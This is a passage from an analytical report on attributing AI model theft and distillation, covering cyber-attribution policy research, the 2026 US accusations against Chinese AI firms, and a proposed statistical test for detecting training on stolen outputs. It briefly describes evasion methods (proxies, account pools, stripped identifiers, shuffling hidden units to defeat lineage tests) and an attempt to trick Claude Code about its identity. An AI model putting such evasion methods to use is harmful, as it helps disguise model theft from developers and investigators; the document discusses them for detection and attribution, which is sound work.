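If Anthropic compared numbat with its own checkpoint and found a match, it would still have to decide whether to tell anyone. An announcement would alert other companies and might prompt witnesses to come forward, but it would also confirm to anyone seeking a stolen frontier model that numbat was genuine. Governments face a similar choice when they identify an intruder, and they have faced it often enough for researchers to study how they decide.

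### Deciding whether to go public

A government can announce what it knows, complain privately to the responsible state, or share the information only with its own agencies and a few partners. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, set out a framework for choosing among these options. They want officials to decide what an announcement is meant to achieve, preferably before any intrusion happens, because a government that decides afterwards lets the intruder set its priorities.

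They describe six possible goals. A government may want to mark some conduct as unacceptable, to deter or stop an intruder, or to make the intruder lose time and tools. It may want to help potential victims defend themselves or to build solidarity with allies. It may also want to raise the standing of the agencies that did the work, which can help them secure funding.

The same announcement can achieve one of these goals and fail at another. A group at Columbia University studied disclosures about nine hacking groups and concluded that they had plainly failed as deterrence. But the hackers often went quiet for a while afterwards, so the disclosures had at least delayed them. Some attackers may even welcome the attention. Egloff and Smeets imagine ISIS briefly overwhelming British government websites. Naming ISIS wouldn't shame it, and might make a minor disruption look like evidence of a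 serious capability.

Once officials are clear about their goal, they have to consider four sets of factors that could help or hinder it. The first is how certain they are and what intelligence they would lose by speaking publicly. The second is how serious the incident was and whether their own state does the same thing. Spying, for example, is a poor subject for an announcement about norms because most states spy. The third is their relations with the accused state and what else is on the diplomatic calendar. The fourth is what they will do next, since an accusation may open the way to sanctions or a joint statement with allies, but may also prejudice a trial or provoke a response.

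The framework is useful mainly as a list of things that officials in a hurry might forget. It doesn't assign weights to them, and Egloff and Smeets don't present it as a model that produces an answer. Their general advice is that more public attribution isn't always better.

### Persuading others without exposing sources

Their main example shows how easy the decision to publish can be with the right kind of evidence. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU in a hired car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government waited until October, after coordinating with allies, to show the press the men's passports, photographs of the equipment, and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the Moscow airport.

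This evidence was persuasive, and the Dutch and British services lost little or nothing by publishing it, because the Russians already knew the Dutch had caught them. If the Dutch had instead learned of the plan by breaking into the GRU's computers, they might have been just as certain, but showing how they knew would have revealed to the GRU which computers to clean.

Evidence that would convince a sceptic often includes details that would help an intruder work out how he was identified. He can then change his methods, and a source inside his organisation may be in danger. If a government publishes strong evidence once, people may also expect it every time. But if it publishes nothing, other countries have to trust it, and the accused can easily deny the charge.

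Governments usually give up some persuasiveness when they attribute cyber operations. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compared 164 official attributions: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. All of them described the operation and named an actor, which ranged from individual officers to just a hacking group's label. Only some mentioned evidence. Some of those said where it came from, such as a police investigation or a security firm's report, but a few gave no details. In 2017, for example, a White House official said only that the United States was attributing WannaCry "with evidence", and Germany once referred to reliable findings without describing them.

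Even fewer attributions stated a probability. Japan said in 2021 that the Chinese government was "highly likely" to be behind a group called APT40. Australia gave no confidence level or likelihood in any of its 17 attributions, although its former cyber ambassador hinted that it aimed for proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The public seldom sees the distinctions that intelligence analysts make in their own reports.

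Rupp and Paulus did not investigate whether the attributions were correct, or whether attributions with more evidence convinced more people. The four countries they studied are also allies, so the results may not describe how other states behave.

Governments most readily publish technical evidence. Their advisories often list indicators that a company can use to check its own network for a particular group of intruders. Connecting that group to a government takes intelligence and political judgement, which usually stay secret. An advisory can therefore give readers many pages of useful technical information but no way to check its claim that a government was responsible.

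An agency can protect its own sources by relying on somebody else's published work. In March 2023, German and South Korean agencies warned about a group called KIMSUKY without directly accusing anyone. A footnote said that security specialists regularly linked the group to North Korea's intelligence service. But citing the specialists adds no support if they were wrong, and a reader could mistake the warning for a second, independent attribution.

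### The accusations of 2026

American officials began accusing Chinese companies of distillation soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The accusations became more formal and specific in 2026.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo accusing China of campaigns on an "industrial scale". He promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to Security Management. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and warned other countries about them. On 22 July, Kratsios focused on a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The National Security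 Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then issued a joint advisory on 8 September.

The April memo came shortly before President Trump was due in Beijing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he was expected to press for economic concessions there. Egloff and Smeets note that an accusation made before a summit can create leverage or spoil the talks. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking while the two countries were preparing for a summit, and cybersecurity moved up the agenda. Trump's trip may help explain when Kratsios made his accusation, but it is not evidence of whether he was right.

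#### What the agencies claim

The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies. The table lists the accusation against each. Some of the Z.AI details come from the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

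| Company | Period | American models it used | Purpose, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Twelve, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Training Kimi K2 (with GPT-4o data) and Kimi K3 (with Claude Fable 5 data) |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving coding, customer service and other skills |
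| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving reasoning and coding in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Improving coding and agent skills in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies state as fact what the companies did. They use "likely" only for the claim that the Chinese government knew about it. On the US scale, "likely" means a 55–80% probability, which leaves a 20–45% chance that the government didn't know.

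Saying that a government knew is also a fairly mild charge. Healey's scale of state responsibility has ten levels, and the third-lowest is for a government that knows what third parties are doing but takes no official action. The agencies can support what they wrote without showing that Beijing ordered or paid for anything. A headline that China's government was stealing American models would go well beyond what they wrote.

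In the advisory, the agencies attribute conduct by identifying who sent the queries. They also make a claim about the origin of particular models by identifying which ones the answers helped to train. That claim is about training data, which is very different from saying that Kimi K3 contains weights from Claude. The agencies go further when they call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these, like Anthropic's totals, don't show how much the answers contributed to the finished models.

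#### What supports the claims

According to Help Net Security, the advisory describes how the companies hide by using proxies and pools of accounts, as Anthropic had reported, and by stripping identifying information from their requests. The agencies also list warning signs, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once.

These signs should help a provider notice distillation, but they do little to show who is behind it. An account that is active around the clock looks much the same whether it belongs to Moonshot, Alibaba or a customer with a badly written program. The advisory's passage on DeepSeek has only one footnote, which cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the cost of training V3.

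The advisory is probably based on real evidence. The agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product, a detail that would typically come from reading the prompts. Anthropic had already said in February that it had traced three of the six companies through its records. But readers can't tell how much the agencies investigated independently and how much they repeated what American companies had told them. If they mostly repeated Anthropic, the advisory gives the February accusation official backing but little new evidence.

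Some of the advisory's claims can be checked against public release dates, and they conflict with those dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek first released R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, which is also after "mid-2025", when the agencies say this activity ended.

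The most likely explanation is careless drafting. DeepSeek revised both models after their first release, and the agencies may have used "V3" for the whole series, which continued into late 2025. That explanation doesn't work for R1, which was last revised in May. Perhaps somebody merged a list of every American model that DeepSeek had queried with a sentence about two of its products. DeepSeek may still have done most of what the agencies allege, but readers who are asked to trust unpublished evidence can judge the agencies only by the part they published.

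The list for Moonshot also has an odd entry, GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. Moonshot could download it and collect as many answers as it liked without an account or a proxy. Listing it as a target of "malicious" distillation makes it harder to tell what the agencies count as malicious.

The claim about Kimi K3 is easier to reconcile with the dates. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Kratsios spoke on 22 July. If K3 was finished by then, and Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable 5, Moonshot had about six weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them. That is long enough for a round of fine-tuning, but too short for Fable 5 to have contributed much to K3's long first phase of training.

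#### The case for the accused

DeepSeek had already answered part of the charge. Its researchers told the referees of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the base model's training data came from the web and would have included text that other companies' models had written. Such text would explain some resemblance without any campaign, but it wouldn't explain the proxies and pools of accounts, if the agencies are right about those.

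The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek's report says that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. People who took it for the full cost of building the model had not read the report carefully, so DeepSeek isn't solely to blame for their mistake.

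A Chinese official could object that the United States is condemning something its own companies do. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* reports that Elon Musk admitted, under cross-examination, to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI, whose Grok the advisory lists among the victims. By Egloff and Smeets's reasoning, this makes distillation a poor choice for an announcement about norms. The United States would have to answer that the offence lies in the fraud and concealment. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the complaint narrower than a charge of stealing capabilities.

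The accuser's identity also matters. Rupp and Paulus report that China began making public attributions in 2020, and it has accused the NSA of breaking into a Chinese military research university. Readers in China have no more reason to take the NSA's word about Moonshot than Americans have to take Beijing's word about the NSA. Russia and Iran routinely call Western attributions unsubstantiated. This is often just a tactic, but it is more effective when the accuser hasn't published the evidence.

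#### What the accusations are for

The advisory looks reasonable as help for defenders. Providers learn what to look for, and the agencies ask them to share what they find, since a company that spreads its requests over five services may look ordinary on each. The distillers can read the advisory too, and will presumably stop running their accounts overnight. The agencies may expect only to slow them down a little, which this would do.

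Deterrence is less promising. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren doubted that the April plan would worry China's laboratories. According to Axios, Kratsios himself gave a different reason for them to stop, which was that models built by distillation might not keep their abilities over time as detection improved.

The recommended countermeasures create a smaller attribution problem. The agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and Help Net Security reports that providers may also move suspected operators to weaker models without telling them. A university that ran an automated experiment all weekend could match several of the warning signs. It would get worse answers without knowing why and, unlike someone accused in public, it couldn't dispute the decision because it wouldn't know about it.

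### Can weight evidence ease the trade-off?

In disputes about lineage, the evidence can be made public to an unusual degree. An investigator who claims that one open-weight model derives from another can publish hashes of both files, the code for the test, and the results for a set of unrelated models. Anyone can then download the same files and repeat the work. Publishing this evidence exposes no informant, and the accused company can't make it disappear if somebody has kept a copy. The Dutch taxi receipt had the same advantages, but sceptics had to trust the people who found it.

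The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model shows the benefit of publishing evidence that others can check. A critic could rerun HonestAGI's measure and show that the score meant little, and nobody had to trust either of them. If HonestAGI had been an intelligence agency citing a secret source, its mistake might have gone uncorrected for years.

Publishing evidence can still help later copiers avoid detection. A developer that recognises its model by a hidden watermark may have to reveal the watermark to prove its case, and the next copier will then know what to remove. The same is true of a secret set of prompts that one model answers in an unusual way. Exact tests of lineage are better here because they don't depend on secrecy, though a copier who reads about the simplest one can defeat it by shuffling the model's hidden units.

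When the supposed original model is closed, outsiders can't repeat a comparison. Even after a perfect match, investigators have to identify the developer and publisher from account records, payments or informants. Those who rely on such evidence have to worry about exposing their sources, as intelligence agencies do.

Weight tests can neither support nor refute the accusations of 2026, which are about distillation. Finding no relationship between the weights of Kimi K3 and Claude would not show whether Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's outputs.

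#### A test for distilled answers

K3's weights, which anyone can download, could still be useful in another way. Claude chooses its words partly at random, so it could have answered each prompt differently. Suppose Anthropic has kept the answers it sent to 10,000 different prompts from the suspected accounts, and now generates one more answer to each prompt from the same model with the same settings. Anyone with K3's weights can calculate to which answer in each pair K3 assigns the higher probability.

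In each pair, the answer Anthropic sent and the new one came from the same model in the same way, and only chance decided which one the customer received. If K3 never learned from the sent answers, it should prefer them in about 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. If K3 preferred the sent answer 5,300 times, the result would be six standard deviations above 5,000, with a p-value of about one in a billion.

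This would avoid much of the trade-off, because the model itself would be evidence of what it was trained on. Moonshot's authorship of K3 isn't in dispute, so Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal the metadata or addresses it used to identify the customer.

Readers would have to trust Anthropic about which answer of each pair it had sent, because a dishonest accuser could simply label the answers K3 preferred as the sent ones. Anthropic could guard against this by depositing a hash of the sent answers with a third party before K3 came out. A customer might also have posted the answers online, where Moonshot could have collected them innocently. If Moonshot rewrote the answers before training on them, K3 might show no preference, so the lack of a preference wouldn't rule out that Moonshot had used them. Because the proxies mix many customers' requests, publishing 10,000 prompts could also expose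 private text from people who had nothing to do with Moonshot. An auditor could run the test confidentially, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

### Who should investigate?

Governments can gather evidence that nobody else can. The FBI was able to search about 1,000 accounts in its investigation of Park Jin Hyok, and an intelligence agency may be able to read a laboratory's internal messages. But a government also has foreign policy and industrial interests to protect. The US government accuses Chinese companies of distillation while it competes with China over AI, and it would find it awkward to decide whether to publish if its agencies found that an American company had done something similar.

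Affected companies have the best records. OpenAI's logs showed which of its models had attacked Hugging Face, and only Anthropic can say what Claude was asked. Companies also know their own models well enough to recognise a copy. But they have many reasons to present the evidence selectively, including rivalry, lobbying and embarrassment about their own security. A company may also choose not to disclose a theft because it doesn't want customers to know.

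In 2017, John Davis and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed moving public attribution from governments to an independent body. Their report, *Stateless Attribution*, recommended a global consortium of experts from technology companies and universities, with no government members. The consortium would investigate major incidents with the victims' cooperation, use common methods and confidence ratings, and publish its findings so that others could examine them. RAND argued that people had doubted several important attributions because of who made them, and might believe an independent body.

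The consortium proposal faces strong objections. The consortium would have no spies and no power to search accounts, so it would do worst on difficult cases, where Rid and Buchanan found that investigators needed much more than technical sources. It would depend on victims for evidence, and they could choose what to hand over. Many of the best specialists work for companies that sell to one government or another, so an accused state could still call the consortium biased. Getting states to support it would also be slow. UN members have so far agreed only that future work could consider a common understanding of attribution.

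These objections are weaker for questions about lineage. Comparing two open models doesn't require a search warrant, and an independent body could be small and quick. For closed models, it could compare both companies' weights in confidence and publish only the result, which neither company could do alone. Persuading the accused company to take part would be difficult. A company with nothing to hide could easily clear itself this way, so a refusal would count somewhat against it. But a company might also refuse because it didn't want to give outsiders access to its most valuable file.

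Distillation cases would be harder because the body would need both the provider's logs and the accused company's training data. Moonshot is unlikely to open its data to a group of American specialists. A group with Chinese members might have a better chance of seeing it, but Anthropic would then have to decide whether to share its logs with that group.

Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks the evidence matters more than the institution. In *The Law & Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), she argued that international law should require a state that publicly blames another for a cyber-attack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. She thinks an international body could help, but that it should add to the existing mix of governments, companies and researchers rather than replace them. Several investigators with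 different interests are more likely to catch one another's mistakes. For example, Kaspersky exposed a false flag in the Olympic Destroyer malware that might have fooled a single official investigator.

Governments have resisted a legal duty to publish evidence because they worry about exposing their sources. Such a duty might lead them to say nothing when even a bare warning would be useful. An accuser who has to publish something could also choose fragments that look convincing and are safe to release, and withhold whatever doesn't fit. Eichensehr's standard partly addresses the worry about sources because it requires only enough evidence for somebody else to test the claim.

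The United States has moved some way towards her position. In 2021 it told the UN that it saw no legal obligation to reveal evidence, but that public attributions should include enough to allow corroboration or cross-checking "wherever feasible", as Rupp and Paulus record. It is fair to apply that test to the September advisory, even though it mainly accuses companies, because a named company can lose customers or face sanctions without a court hearing. Outsiders can use the published warning signs to look for distillation and can compare the release dates, but they can't use the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot to check that either company sent the queries. The agencies might have good reasons for withholding some evidence, but they could still have given a confidence level for each company or said how much of the evidence came from the American firms.

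No government, standards body or industry group appears to have published an agreed procedure for attributing a set of weights to a developer. Researchers have published tests of lineage, and Zhu and colleagues offer theirs to independent auditors, but a procedure would also need to specify who should hold the reference copy, how many unrelated models to compare, and whether the accused should see the result before everyone else. An investigator who finds a match today has to decide all of that alone, quite possibly while journalists are already asking whose model it is.
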